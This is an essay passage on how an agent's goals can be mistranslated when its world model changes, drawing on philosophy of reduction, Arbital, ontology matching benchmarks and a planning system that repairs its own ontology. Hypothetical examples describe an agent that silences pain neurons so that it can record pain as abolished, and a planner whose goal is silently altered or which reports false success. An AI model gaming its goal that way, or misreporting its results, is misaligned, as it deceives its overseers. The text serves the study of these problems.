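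One objection is that scientists now define temperature as kinetic energy, so they need no bridge law. Nagel called this "unwitting double talk". Scientists can redefine the word, but the sentence they then derive from mechanics looks like the gas law and means something different. To derive the original law, they must still assume that whatever has a certain temperature in the old sense also has it in the new sense.

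Nagel's reply also applies to goals. An agent that redefines "temperature" in its goal keeps the goal's wording, but it needs some reason to believe that the old and new quantities correspond wherever it will act.

### Keeping a gas at 300 K

Helium is close to a monatomic ideal gas, so the mean kinetic energy per atom is (3/2)kT. At 300 K, or 27 °C, this is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose an agent has to keep a tank of helium at 300 K and scores each state by how close its temperature is to that target. After switching to a model that contains only atoms, the agent can average their kinetic energies, convert the average into a temperature and score it as before. This is de Blanc's U∘φ with no uncertainty in the map, and the agent will prefer the same states as before.

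Even this translation needs care, because only disordered motion counts toward temperature. If the tank is on an airliner flying at 250 meters a second, the plane's motion adds an average of 2.1 × 10⁻²² joules to each atom's kinetic energy relative to the ground, as much as heating the gas by 10 K would. An agent that measures speeds relative to the ground would therefore cool the gas to 290 K. A programmer who had always worked with tanks on the ground could easily leave out the word "disordered".

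### Temperatures below zero

Some systems have a temperature that does not consist in motion at all. Certain atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and physicists call this property spin. In a magnetic field, the simplest of these nuclei can point along the field, which is their state of lower energy, or against it. They can exchange energy and settle into equilibrium while staying in place in a crystal, so the bridge law for gases doesn't apply to them. Physicists use a more general definition:

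1/T = ∂S/∂E

Here S is the entropy, k times the natural logarithm of the number of ways to arrange the system at energy E. The right-hand side is the rate at which entropy rises as energy is added. For a monatomic ideal gas, the number of arrangements grows in proportion to E^(3N/2), which makes the rate 3Nk/(2E). Setting this rate equal to 1/T gives E = (3/2)NkT, so the general definition yields the old bridge law for the gas.

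If n of the N spins are in the upper state and the gap between the two states is ε, the same definition gives 1/T = (k/ε) ln((N − n)/n). When every spin is in the lower state, there is only one arrangement. Adding energy increases the number of arrangements until half the spins are in the upper state. Beyond that point, adding energy reduces the number, so the temperature is negative. The table uses a gap of 4.55 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is far larger than in real nuclei but gives round numbers:

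| Share of spins in the upper state | Temperature |
|---|---|
| 10% | 150 K |
| 25% | 300 K |
| 40% | 813 K |
| 50% | infinite |
| 60% | −813 K |
| 75% | −300 K |
| 90% | −150 K |

Energy increases down the table, and the system gets hotter all the way down. A system at a negative temperature gains entropy by losing energy, so it gives up energy to anything at a positive temperature that it touches. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature in a crystal of lithium fluoride in 1951.

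Suppose an agent has to keep the spins as close to 300 K as possible and measures closeness by subtracting temperatures. It would prefer to have 90% of them in the upper state rather than 40%, because −150 K is closer to 300 K than 813 K is, even though the 90% state is by far the hotter of the two. Similarly, a safety rule against anything above 300 K would allow the three hottest states in the table.

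One remedy is to write the goals in terms of 1/T, which falls steadily as the system gets hotter. The safety rule would then require 1/T to be at least 1/300. This rule and the original agree for any gas, just as the two rules for coins agreed until a forgery turned up.

People had extended the concept of temperature before without this trouble. Nagel imagines someone who knows temperature only as the reading of a mercury thermometer, and who finds "fifteen thousand degrees" meaningless because the thermometer would vaporize long before that. Once he learns about other instruments, the phrase makes sense. That change extended the scale upward, and hotter things still had higher numbers, so a goal such as "as hot as possible" kept its meaning.

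A crystal can also have two temperatures at once. In Purcell and Pound's crystal, the atoms' vibrations were at room temperature while their spins were at a negative temperature. "Keep the crystal at 300 K" is then ambiguous, as "increase the lump's mass" was. Someone who wants to pick up the crystal needs only the vibrations to be at 300 K, because the spins hold too little energy to burn anyone.

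Philosophers often cite heat as the model case of a successful reduction. The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman calls this "entirely misguided" in his *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics* (2016). Spin systems partly support his view, at least against the slogan that temperature is mean kinetic energy.

### Deriving a corrected theory

Real gases obey the Boyle-Charles law only approximately, because their molecules take up room and attract one another. Critics of Nagel complained that a new theory often contradicts the old one slightly, so the old one can't follow from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, this complaint partly misrepresents Nagel, who expected the new theory to "augment or correct" the old laws. He noted that the kinetic theory also yields the more accurate van der Waals law once physicists allow for the molecules'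 size and attraction.

Kenneth Schaffner's definition of reduction, developed in *Approaches to Reduction* (1967), requires scientists to derive a corrected version of the old theory that is strongly analogous to the original. He did not specify how strong the analogy has to be. Votsis and Schurz, in lecture slides, quote him as admitting that this part of the account is "perhaps the most programmatic".

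An agent can't use Schaffner's analogy, however it is defined, to decide whether its goal should follow the correction. Suppose an agent has to keep one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-liter tank at 300 K. If it uses the Boyle-Charles law to work out the temperature from the pressure, it will aim for 24.9 bar. By the van der Waals law, the gas at that pressure is really at about 329 K. When the agent learns this, it can let the gas cool to a true 300 K, at about 22.4 bar. It should do so if the programmer chose 300 K to protect a seal that softens at 310 K. But if the programmer tried many settings and kept "300 K" because it grew the best crystals, cooling the gas will spoil them, because they actually grew best at about 329 K.

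### From smooth reduction to elimination

Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle turned Schaffner's idea into a scale. PhilPapers traces the scale to work by Churchland in 1979 and Bickle in the 1990s, and notes that it is advertised as needing no bridge laws. Scientists build an image of the old theory in only the new theory's terms, derive that image from the new theory under suitable assumptions, and compare it with the original. If the match is close, the reduction is "smooth", and people can conclude that the old theory's objects exist and that the new theory describes them too. If the match is poor, the reduction is "bumpy", and scientists stop believing in the old objects, as they did with phlogiston.

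Bickle places a case at the smooth end of the scale only if the derivation needs no false assumptions. Even the Boyle-Charles law falls a little short of that standard, because its derivation depends on the false assumption that molecules take up no space. Ronald Endicott objected that the bumpy end of the scale is replacement rather than reduction, and that the smooth end repeats Nagel's account.

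A theory's place on this scale is a poor guide to what will happen to a goal, because the scale measures how well the laws of the old and new theories match. The theory of demonic possession lies at the bumpy end, since psychiatry has nothing that resembles a demon. Yet a mother who paid an exorcist so that her son would sleep through the night can pursue the same goal with a psychiatrist, because her goal doesn't depend on there being a demon. Temperature lies near the smooth end, but the agent with the spins still went wrong.

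### One pain, many nervous systems

Churchland's scale compares whole theories, but a single old term may also correspond to many different things in the new theory. This is called multiple realizability, and Fodor's argument about money is based on it. The same difficulty arises for a psychological law that anything in state S goes on to state T. If S is one physical state in some creatures and a quite different one in others, the bridge law has to link S to a list such as "P₁ or P₂ or P₃". Each item might obey its own physical law, but Fodor denied that the combined statement is a law, because the items do not form a natural kind in physics.

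Fodor could still accept that every particular pain is some physical event. Philosophers call this token identity, and distinguish it from type identity, the view that pain in general is one kind of physical event. For an agent that has to lessen pain, token identity ensures that each pain appears somewhere in its physical model, but gives the agent no way to recognize the next one.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes two attempts to save reduction from this argument. Some philosophers accept the whole list as a legitimate type. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim proposed local reductions instead, in which human pain is one neural kind, lizard pain a second and octopus pain a third. Such a reduction could apply to just one individual, or even to one individual in a single condition.

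An agent that knows only the local reduction of pain for humans won't count anything that happens to an octopus as pain. The physical descriptions already on the list of reductions don't provide a reason to add one for octopuses. Someone has to recognize the octopus's state as pain before looking for it in the octopus's nerves.

The human, lizard and octopus states seem to share a role. Functionalists therefore define pain by its role, which might include responding to injury and making the creature try to escape. They disagree about whether "pain" names the role itself or whatever fills it. Suppose the agent has identified human pain with activity in a certain kind of neuron. It could silence those neurons and connect others to play the same role. People would scream as before, but the agent would record that it had abolished pain. If pain is the role, the agent has not abolished it. A philosopher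 who identifies pain with whatever fills the role could also object, since different neurons now fill it.

Defining the goal by the role pain plays blocks this trick, but someone then has to decide what the role includes. If backing away from damage is enough, a robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from a staircase may count as being in pain, whereas requiring complaints in words would mean that babies never feel pain.

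### Rescuing the utility function

Nagel insisted that a physiological explanation of headaches would not show that headaches are illusory. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* takes a similar view of values. Its rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

The article describes an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world outside them to be warm, as people want their friends to be happy, and merely feeling warm would not satisfy them. Then scientists prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. When the species' members picture tiny objects moving around, the picture doesn't feel warm, however fast the objects go. They might despair and conclude that nothing in the universe is really warm and that their nerves have been giving them false impressions.

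Or they might reason that valuable things can have parts. The warm water does contain heat, as they thought, and that heat consists of moving particles. The physical picture of heat leaves them unmoved only because their emotions are tied to an inborn picture, as in LessWrong's account of nihilism. They can make it a rule to imagine warmth whenever they imagine particles in disordered motion. Afterwards, they will still think that a warm summer is better than a cold winter.

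Arbital presents this as a norm, not a discovery. Physics can establish that the universe contains no basic, irreducible heat. But someone who says in despair that "there is really no such thing as heat" is also expressing a view about how to feel, namely that only basic heat deserves warm feelings. The experiments support neither that view nor the rescue.

The article defends its norm by comparing three agents. The first is confused because it can't fit its feelings about warmth to the physics, and it wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased every feeling about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third values disordered kinetic energy the way the first valued warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent, and an argument that assumes either one's values won't persuade the other. So the confused agent can't decide which of them to become just by trying to be consistent.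 Arbital appeals instead to the confused agent's existing intuitions, and suggests that it doesn't seem sensible to become an agent that finds every possible world equally worthless.

That appeal is strongest when an agent stands to lose everything it values. A creature that cares about warmth and friendship, and gives up on warmth, still has friendship to value. The comparison also leaves out some agents that are just as consistent as the third. For example, one agent might value high temperatures and another might value low values of 1/T, and they would disagree about the spins. The argument gives the confused agent some reason to attempt a rescue, but doesn't help it choose between two possible rescues.

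According to Arbital, it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds. Someone who comes to admire the second agent still has the old feelings and may one day change their mind. A machine that erases warmth from its own goals keeps nothing that could make it regret the decision.

### Chili, caloric and God

The default rule doesn't settle every case. The species might have always treated the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable thing, and then learned that a chili in the cupboard is no warmer than a cucumber and burns the tongue because of a chemical. Arbital describes two possible responses. The species could say that there are two kinds of valuable warmth, or the discovery could change how it feels about chilies. The article calls this a more complicated rescue and doesn't choose between the two responses.

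The choice is harder because capsaicin, the chemical in chilies, activates a receptor on nerve cells that also responds to temperatures above about 43 °C. Valuing whatever activates that receptor would still group chilies with fireplaces, but it would replace the species' stated goal of a warm world with a goal about nerves.

Sometimes Arbital advises against rescuing the old belief. Suppose the species had decided that heat is a fluid called caloric, as many chemists once believed, and that this fluid is what makes warm things good. When it learns that caloric doesn't exist, it can return to the wordless feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attach that feeling to kinetic energy, instead of looking for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, Arbital recommends that a believer who held that "right" means what God wills, and then loses faith,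 go back to the moral feelings that made the theory attractive. Dai's doubt still applies, because this approach assumes that the new theory contains something to which the feelings can be attached.

Going back is also possible only for an agent that has earlier feelings or reasons to consult. The article describes imaginary aliens who obey a Hive Queen by instinct and come to doubt that she knows everything. They have no earlier feelings to consult, so they can only adapt the rule they have, perhaps by obeying a queen who knows a great deal. Dai's robot is in the same position because its utility function is its only motivation. Its owner has older reasons for wanting the coins, but those reasons are not in the robot.

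People would also lose some of their best moral convictions if they discarded every one with a factual mistake in its history. Arbital notes, for example, that Christian beliefs about souls contributed to opposition to slavery. But the article also says that most explicit moral theories today are incoherent, evil or both, which is a reason not to preserve them all. It leaves open which theories an AI should keep when it works out what a person would want with fuller knowledge.

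### Does a bridge law carry value with it?

An agent choosing among tanks of helium needs only a bridge law. If temperature and disordered kinetic energy always go together, an agent that pursues either one also gets the other. This is true even if bridge laws state only correlations, as some philosophers think. But a bridge law is too weak to serve as a general justification for moving value from a thing to its parts.

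Value may belong to a pattern rather than to its parts. A helium atom with the mean kinetic energy at 300 K travels at about 1,370 meters a second. An agent that transferred its temperature goal to individual atoms might want every one of them to move at exactly that speed. In a real gas at 300 K, many atoms are much slower and many much faster, so the agent would have to counteract every collision to keep their speeds equal. The bridge law relates temperature to an average over all the atoms, so the goal doesn't set a target for any single atom.

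Learning what something is made of can also show that it was never worth having. Suppose a family treasures a tonic they credit with curing their grandmother, and a chemist finds that it is sugar water. This identity is as sound as any in physics, but the family valued the tonic for its power to heal, which sugar water lacks. Heat is different because the motion of particles does everything that heat did, such as melting ice and spreading from hot things to cold ones. Nagel's condition of derivability requires scientists to show that the old laws still hold, so an agent can check whether the derivation recovers the features it valued.

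Even a complete derivation might not be enough to get the species from "heat is kinetic energy" to "value kinetic energy". A boy who thinks he has seen a magician fly is disappointed to learn about the wires. They explain everything he saw, but he wanted there to be no such explanation. Arbital would call it a strange demand on the universe that valuable things have no parts, and in the case of warmth most people would probably agree. But the species still has to judge that being basic was never part of what it valued. Nagel's account does not include that premise. Arbital adds it and openly calls it a value judgment.

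### Sellars's two images

One reader of the Arbital article defended the opposite view, that felt heat is basic and disordered kinetic energy is only a model of it. The reader pointed out that the ontology keeps changing while people's native picture of the world stays the same. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had considered and rejected a more developed version of this view half a century earlier.

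Sellars's *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962) contrasts two pictures of people in the world. The manifest image is the framework in which people first became aware of themselves. Careful observation and statistics have refined it, but it contains no imperceptible things postulated to explain perceptible ones. The scientific image includes such things. Each is meant to be a complete picture.

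Sellars describes three ways to relate a table or an ice cube to its particles. The object might be its particles, as a forest is its trees. It might be what really exists, with the particles as a useful symbolic device, which is close to the reader's view. Or it might be the way a system of particles appears to human minds, the view Sellars favored.

Sellars thought a ladder could easily be explained in terms of its parts. None of the pieces of wood is a ladder, but together they are one because of their shapes and how they fit together. A pink ice cube is harder to explain this way, because every region of it, however small, looks pink, while the particles have no color. Sellars concluded that being pink can't consist in an arrangement of particles in the way that being a ladder consists in an arrangement of wood.

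Arbital treats heat like the ladder, and compares it to a sock, which is just woven threads. This works for heat in the outside world, but less clearly for feelings. Sellars thought that thoughts could be brain processes because we conceive of a thought by its role, as we conceive of a chess piece by its moves, whatever its shape. But we conceive of a sensation by its quality. He found a sensation of color to be smooth in the same way as the ice cube, and thought nothing in a collection of separate neurons matched that smoothness. He hoped that a future physics without particles at its base might include sensations. If he was right, an agent could translate a goal about people's beliefs much more easily than a goal about their pain.

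Sellars comes closest to Arbital's principle in his discussion of persons. He argues that calling someone a person means not only describing them but also thinking of them and oneself as members of a community, bound by rights and duties. The community's principles are shared intentions of the form "We shall do A in circumstances C", and to think such a thought is to rehearse an intention, not to classify anything. He therefore denies that anyone could rebuild the concept of a person from the concepts of physics. He thinks we should instead join the language of intentions to the scientific image, and describe our actions and circumstances in scientific terms. The world of physics would then become "our world and no longer an alien appendage".

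Sellars thus anticipated Arbital's claim that physics can neither supply norms nor take them away. Arbital introduces its principle by analogy with "saving the phenomena", the rule that new theories must reproduce old observations. Sellars used a similar phrase when he said he wanted to find a realism that would "save the appearances" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*).

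Sellars did not anticipate the default rule that value passes from X to Y, and he gave no procedure for rewriting a particular goal, though his proposal clearly needs one. The intention "We shall relieve pain" doesn't describe anything, so advances in neuroscience can't make it false. But once people describe their circumstances in scientific terms, as Sellars wanted, they have to say which states of which nerves count as pain. People who share the intention could still disagree about whether an octopus's nerve states qualify.

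## Ontology matching and a planning agent that repairs its own ontology

A computer can use an agreement about which nerve states count as pain only after someone writes it down. Knowledge engineers routinely write down such agreements, because organizations that exchange data rarely use the same terms for the same things. Most of this work is mundane, such as merging two product catalogs or converting hospital records to new disease codes.

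In *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* (2007), Fiona McNeill and Alan Bundy divide a formal ontology into a signature and a theory. The signature defines the vocabulary, including the number and types of arguments each relation takes. The theory contains statements in that vocabulary that are assumed to be true. In a school canteen's ontology, the signature might include the classes "groundnut" and "legume", and the theory might include the statement that every groundnut is a legume.

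Ontology matching is the task of finding correspondences between two ontologies. In the standard textbook, *Ontology Matching* by Jérôme Euzenat and Pavel Shvaiko, a correspondence consists of an entity from each ontology, a relation between them and usually a confidence from 0 to 1. The relation is most often equivalence, but one class can also be broader or narrower than another, or disjoint from it. *A New Method for the Semantic Integration of Multiple OWL Ontologies* (2018) uses the word "mapping" only for correspondences that run in one direction and give each term at most one counterpart. De Blanc's φ is close to a mapping in this sense, except that it can split a state among several counterparts.

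### How a program finds correspondences

Suppose the canteen changes suppliers, and its ordering software has to match its own list of ingredients to the new supplier's. The simplest method compares names. Edit distance, for example, is the smallest number of letters and spaces to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. The canteen's "groundnut" is two edits from the supplier's "ground nuts" but six from its "peanut". Groundnut is another name for peanut, while the supplier's ground nuts are chopped hazelnuts and almonds, so this method picks the wrong pair.

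Other methods use different evidence:

- **Structure.** The program compares each term's neighbors. If it has already matched "lentil" on both lists, and groundnuts and peanuts each appear beside lentils, peanut becomes a better candidate.
- **Shared instances.** The program looks for things that both sides have classified. If every jar that the canteen files under "groundnut" is one that the supplier files under "peanut", the classes probably match, however different their names.
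- **Logical repair.** A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the two ontologies and the correspondences together. Suppose the supplier classes ground nuts as tree nuts, and no tree nut is a legume. Matching them to groundnuts, which are legumes, would then mean that groundnuts can't exist, so the program drops a correspondence. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) describes how a matcher called LogMap repairs its own candidates in this way as it runs.
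- **Language models.** A model trained on enough text can recognize "groundnut" and "peanut" as synonyms. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025), in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, tested one version of their matcher with commercial models and another with open-source ones.

Most matchers combine several of these methods.

### Scoring the matches

Researchers score a matcher by comparing its correspondences with a reference set that people have made or checked. Precision is the share of the matcher's correspondences that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the matcher found. The F-measure combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R).

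The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative has run comparisons of this kind for about twenty years. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems and 12 sets of tests. In one test, matchers link 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy to 3,304 classes of human anatomy. The best system, Matcha, proposed 1,485 correspondences, with a precision of 0.951, a recall of 0.931 and an F-measure of 0.941. About 73 of its pairs were wrong, and it missed about 105. A baseline that pairs only identical names had a precision of 0.997 but a recall of 0.622.

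Scores were much lower for ontologies about organizing conferences, where the best average F-measure was 0.65. People don't always agree on which correspondences between these ontologies are correct, and one version of the reference scores each correspondence by the share of people who accepted it.

Matchers did worst when the categories differed in more than name. A new set of tests covers relations other than equivalence, mostly between product classifications. For two of the industrial classifications, eClass and UNSPSC, the reference alignment contains 329 equivalences and 55,573 overlaps, in which each class includes only part of the other. No system's average F-measure reached 0.10 on the five industrial tests. Cross-cutting changes produce overlaps, so matchers are least reliable for the changes that make goals hardest to translate. Even a correctly identified overlap would not be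 enough to translate a goal, because it doesn't specify which part of the new class the goal covers.

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues also see a plateau in how well existing methods perform. But a better matcher would only reproduce the reference set more closely, and that set doesn't record what anyone wants to use the correspondences for.

### One wrong pair in a hundred

Suppose the canteen has 100 ingredients, each with one counterpart on the supplier's list. A matcher proposes 100 correspondences and gets 95 right, so its precision, recall and F-measure are all 0.95, slightly better than Matcha's result on anatomy. One of its five mistakes is matching groundnuts with ground nuts.

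The canteen's software must plan the cheapest adequate lunch for each child and never give groundnuts to Tom, who is allergic. Translated into the supplier's terms, the rule now bans chopped hazelnuts and almonds for Tom but allows peanuts. If peanuts are the cheapest source of protein on the list, the software will choose them for him repeatedly. A matcher with a precision of only 0.60 would have kept him safe if its 60 correct pairs had included groundnut and peanut.

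The F-measure gives every pair the same weight, as de Blanc's total does with every state, but Tom's safety depends mostly on one pair. A goal that uses more terms is at greater risk. If the five mistakes fall at random, a goal that uses ten of the hundred terms has a 58% chance of avoiding all five, and one that uses twenty has a 32% chance. Real mistakes tend to fall on terms with misleading names rather than at random.

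A person could check the pairs that the goal uses, which is easy when the rule names groundnuts. In the 2025 tests, organizers let some matchers query a simulated user. LogMap queried the user about 1,164 anatomy pairs, and its precision rose from 0.916 to 0.988 when all the answers were correct. It selected those pairs using similarity patterns and logical conflicts. An agent with a goal could ask first about the pairs that would change its decisions most.

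The agent would take more risk by asking only about pairs in which the matcher has low confidence. In a test on ontologies for recycling and reusing materials, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues were surprised to find that every pair Matcha rated with its highest confidence was wrong.

Even a perfect score might not protect Tom. The new supplier also sells lupin flour, which the canteen has never used. Lupin is related to the peanut, and some people with peanut allergies react to it. Nothing on the old list corresponds to lupin, so the reference has no pair for it, and a matcher loses no points for leaving it unmatched. The old rule then allows lupin flour in Tom's lunch. Lupin is an edge case like carbon-14, but here the new term has no counterpart, which at least gives the program a visible sign that it should ask.

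### Queries that survive a new schema

Database engineers have a standard of success closer to what an agent needs. A database's schema defines its tables and their columns, and a query is a request for information from them. When engineers change the schema, they often need old queries to keep returning the same answers, so they rewrite the queries to fit the new tables.

For example, suppose the canteen has one table listing each child, the dish they ate and any allergen in their portion. The new schema has one table of children and dishes, and another of dishes and allergens. The old query "Which children ate groundnuts?" searched the single table, so the new version must first join the two new tables wherever they name the same dish, then search the result. If Q is the old query and φ is the function that rebuilds the old table from the new ones, the new query is Q∘φ, which has the same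 form as de Blanc's U∘φ.

The rewriting is correct if the two queries return the same answers for every possible state of the data. This test is stricter than an F-measure, and it checks what people want to keep, which is the answers to their queries. A utility function is also a kind of query, since it takes a description of a state and returns a number, so an exact φ would preserve the numbers a robot gives to every state its old model could describe.

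But an exact φ doesn't always exist. Suppose the cook makes Anna's satay with groundnuts and Tom's without. The old table can record this, because it lists allergens for each child's portion. After the change, satay is a single dish that appears with groundnuts in one row and without them in another. Joining the tables pairs both children with both versions, so the new query wrongly reports that Tom ate groundnuts. Rewriting the query can't fix this, because the new tables don't record which child had which version.

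Someone also has to supply φ, and McNeill and Bundy note that research on query translation tends to depend on mapping rules that users provide. Even a perfect rewriting would answer only the old question, so it would list the children who ate groundnuts and leave out those who ate lupin flour.

### May a mapping teach an ontology anything new?

According to *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024), the conservativity principle requires that connecting two ontologies not change the relationships between terms within either one. Engineers usually test a weaker version, which only forbids the correspondences from creating new subclass relationships between classes in the same ontology.

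The whale trial provides an example. Suppose the oil traders' ontology classes whales and cod as fish, while the zoologists' ontology classes cod as fish and whales as mammals. If a matcher pairs the terms with the same names, the traders' belief that every whale is a fish carries over to the zoologists' terms, which violates conservativity.

If the zoologists' ontology also states that no mammal is a fish, then nothing can be a whale, which is a worse result. *What can knowledge graph alignment gain with Neuro-Symbolic learning approaches?* (2023) describes a separate rule against this, the consistency principle, under which every named class must be able to have members. Checking only that the combined ontology doesn't contradict itself can easily miss this fault, since a world without whales would satisfy the ontology. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) points out that a hundred classes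 could be empty in this way, and criticizes the fact that people still run the weaker check in practice.

These rules detect faults that an F-measure does not. The table shows the 2025 results for the conference ontologies, with violations added up over all pairs of ontologies:

| System | Average F-measure | Conservativity violations | Consistency violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 111 | 107 |
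| LogMap | 0.64 | 21 | 0 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 90 | 115 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 101 | 136 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 81 | 39 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 97 | 18 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 2 | 0 |

ALIN and LogMap have almost the same F-measure, but ALIN's correspondences add five times as many unwarranted relations.

Logic alone still doesn't determine how to repair the whale example, because dropping either the fish pair or the whale pair removes both faults and satisfies both principles. Suppose an inspector has to apply the traders' rule about fish oil to barrels labeled in the zoologists' terms. If he drops the fish pair, a whale is still a whale to the traders, and therefore a fish, so he inspects its oil. If he drops the whale pair, the zoologists' whale is a mammal and no mammal is a fish, so the oil goes on sale uninspected. He has to know the purpose of the inspection to choose between the repairs, since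 the names match exactly in both pairs and confidence therefore doesn't favor either one.

Conservativity can be undesirable. For example, the canteen's ontology might treat nougat and groundnut products as unrelated classes, while the supplier's ontology classes its nougat as a peanut product. Correct correspondences would then make nougat a kind of groundnut product in the canteen's ontology. This violates conservativity, but the canteen needs that information before it gives nougat to Tom. Enforcing conservativity protects the meanings of old terms by excluding new information about them, yet an agent usually changes its ontology to gain new information.

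### A planner that changes its ontology

Unlike a matcher, the Ontology Repair System (ORS) has a goal of its own. McNeill and Bundy developed it at the University of Edinburgh for software agents that need services from one another. In her doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Ontology Refinement*, McNeill (2006) observes that people can usually explain a word the other person doesn't know, but a mismatch between software agents' ontologies makes communication fail.

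McNeill and Bundy contrast their approach with the "God's view" of ordinary matching, in which someone outside sees two complete ontologies and leaves both unchanged. ORS has access only to its own ontology and what other agents reveal in conversation. It changes its ontology only after a plan has failed, and then as little as possible. *On Repairing Reasoning Reversals via Representational Refinements* describes this ontology as the system's world model, so ORS has the main parts of an ontological crisis: a goal, a world model and a reason to change the model while pursuing the goal.

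The system works in a loop:

1. The planning agent receives a goal, and a planner uses the ontology to find a series of actions that should achieve it.
2. The agent records which rules and facts justify each action.
3. It asks other agents to carry out the actions. They may question it first.
4. If an agent refuses, ORS diagnoses a fault in its own ontology, repairs it and makes a new plan.

The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or can no longer find a plan.

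In McNeill and Bundy's example, a researcher's software assistant has to submit the final version of a paper and arrange a trip to the conference. It sends the paper as a PostScript file. The publication agent asks whether the file is a PDF and refuses it when the assistant answers no. McNeill and Bundy call this a surprising question, because nothing in the assistant's ontology indicated that the format mattered. ORS adds the PDF format to the conditions for sending a paper, and the new plan converts the file first.

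Registration then fails. The assistant expected the registration agent to ask whether it had 100 units of money, but the question also mentioned a credit card. ORS infers that its relation "Money" lacks an argument for the type of payment, adds one and plans again. This repair changes the signature as well as the theory, because the old vocabulary could not express the difference between cash and credit.

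ORS chooses a diagnosis by comparing what the other agent asked with what it expected:

| Before the refusal | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A question gave a known relation an extra argument | The relation lacks a detail | Add the argument |
| A question left out an argument | The relation has an unnecessary detail | Remove the argument |
| A question had an argument of an unexpected type | The relation has the wrong type of argument | Change the type |
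| A question used a broader or narrower relation | The rule is too specific or too general | Replace the relation |
| A question matched no known condition | The rule lacks a condition | Add the condition |
| All questions were expected | The last answer was unacceptable | Require a different answer, or stop using the rule |
| There were no questions | The agent can't do the task, a belief is false, or an unknown condition applies | Ask about the first two; otherwise stop using the rule |

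If a belief turns out to be false, ORS traces it back through the plan. ORS deletes the belief if it was in the original ontology. If the belief came from an earlier action, ORS checks with the agent that performed that action.

Some repairs leave ORS with incomplete facts. After ORS adds a type of payment to "Money", it can put "credit card" in the fact that the registration agent asked about, but it has no value for other facts about money. It puts placeholders in those facts, which it then can't use in planning. McNeill and Bundy state that only a person could be guaranteed to fill in the placeholders correctly.

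### What the tests measured

McNeill and Bundy first ran ORS on seven ontologies, giving the planning agent a slightly different version from the one the other agents used. Three came from existing ontologies and four from planning scenarios. ORS repaired every kind of mismatch they had designed it to repair.

They then compared versions of large existing ontologies and judged, for each difference, whether ORS could repair it if it made a plan fail. They judged 38.8% of all differences repairable. That share rose to 45.0% when they excluded changes to comments and formatting and cases they couldn't classify, and to 70.8% when they also excluded differences that ORS's restricted language could not express or that planning could never reveal. Almost 9% of all differences were arbitrary changes or combinations of several mismatches, which ORS was not built to handle.

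The 70.8% figure is the fairest measure of the diagnostic method, and 38.8% is closer to what an agent could expect if its world model changed in ways nobody had planned for. Both figures measure whether ORS can correct its ontology so that another agent will cooperate. Bundy has continued to work on automatic repair. *Automating Theory Repair in First Order Logic* (Wong, Li and Bundy, 2023) extends a system that combines conceptual change with belief revision and abduction (adding assumptions that would explain an observation).

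### When the repaired term is in the goal

The repairs to the assistant's ontology changed its beliefs about how to get the paper published and the researcher registered, but not its goal. Similarly, people who stopped believing in bad air still wanted to avoid fever. ORS preserves a goal well in such cases. The goal also helps determine which repairs are worth making, since ORS doesn't repair a mismatch that never interferes with a plan.

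A repair might instead change a term that occurs in the goal. McNeill and Bundy don't describe any step that rewrites the goal. In their design, the repair module takes the ontology and a diagnosis and returns an updated ontology. The planner receives the goal separately. If the updated ontology makes the goal unreachable, the planner finds no plan and the system reports failure.

Suppose the researcher's goal is to have 100 units of money left after booking the trip. After ORS adds a type of payment to "Money", the goal still has the old form, with no type. The planner would presumably find no way to achieve it and stop, much as Dai's robot crashed.

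A designer could extend the repair to the goal by treating the goal like any other statement about money. The goal would then get a placeholder, and the agent would have to wait for a person to fill it in. If the agent instead filled in "credit card", as it did for the registration fee, it would aim to leave the researcher with 100 units of credit, which is no use to someone who wanted cash for a taxi.

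Removing an argument from a relation would be more dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, the planning agent expects the relation "Submitted-Paper" to include a paper, an author and a conference, but another agent asks a question that includes only the paper and the author. ORS therefore removes the conference from the relation and from every statement that uses it. If this repair also applied to the goal "submit my paper to the AI conference", the goal would become "submit my paper". The planner would find a plan for this new goal, and the agent could carry it out without any failure by sending the paper to any conference that would accept it.

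Extending the repairs to goals would also let other agents change the goal. ORS accepts what these agents tell it because they control the services it needs and because McNeill and Bundy assume they are helpful and honest. A registration agent knows best how people can pay for registration, but it has no special knowledge of what the researcher wants. If repairs applied to goals, it could change the researcher's goal just by asking an odd question.

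Leaving the goal unchanged doesn't protect it from every mismatch in meaning, because ORS looks for faults only after a failure. In one of the paper's rules, sending a paper while submissions are open makes "Accepted-Paper" true. Suppose the researcher uses that term in the goal to mean that the paper will appear in the proceedings, while the publication agent uses it to mean that the file has arrived. Every action would succeed, and ORS would report success even if the paper never appeared in the proceedings.

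## Hospital payments under a new disease classification

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, was paying hospitals about $119 billion a year under rules written in one set of disease codes. From October 1, 2015, hospitals had to describe their patients in a different set. Officials had to revise the rules before the first bills in the new codes arrived, whereas ORS repairs its ontology after a plan has failed.

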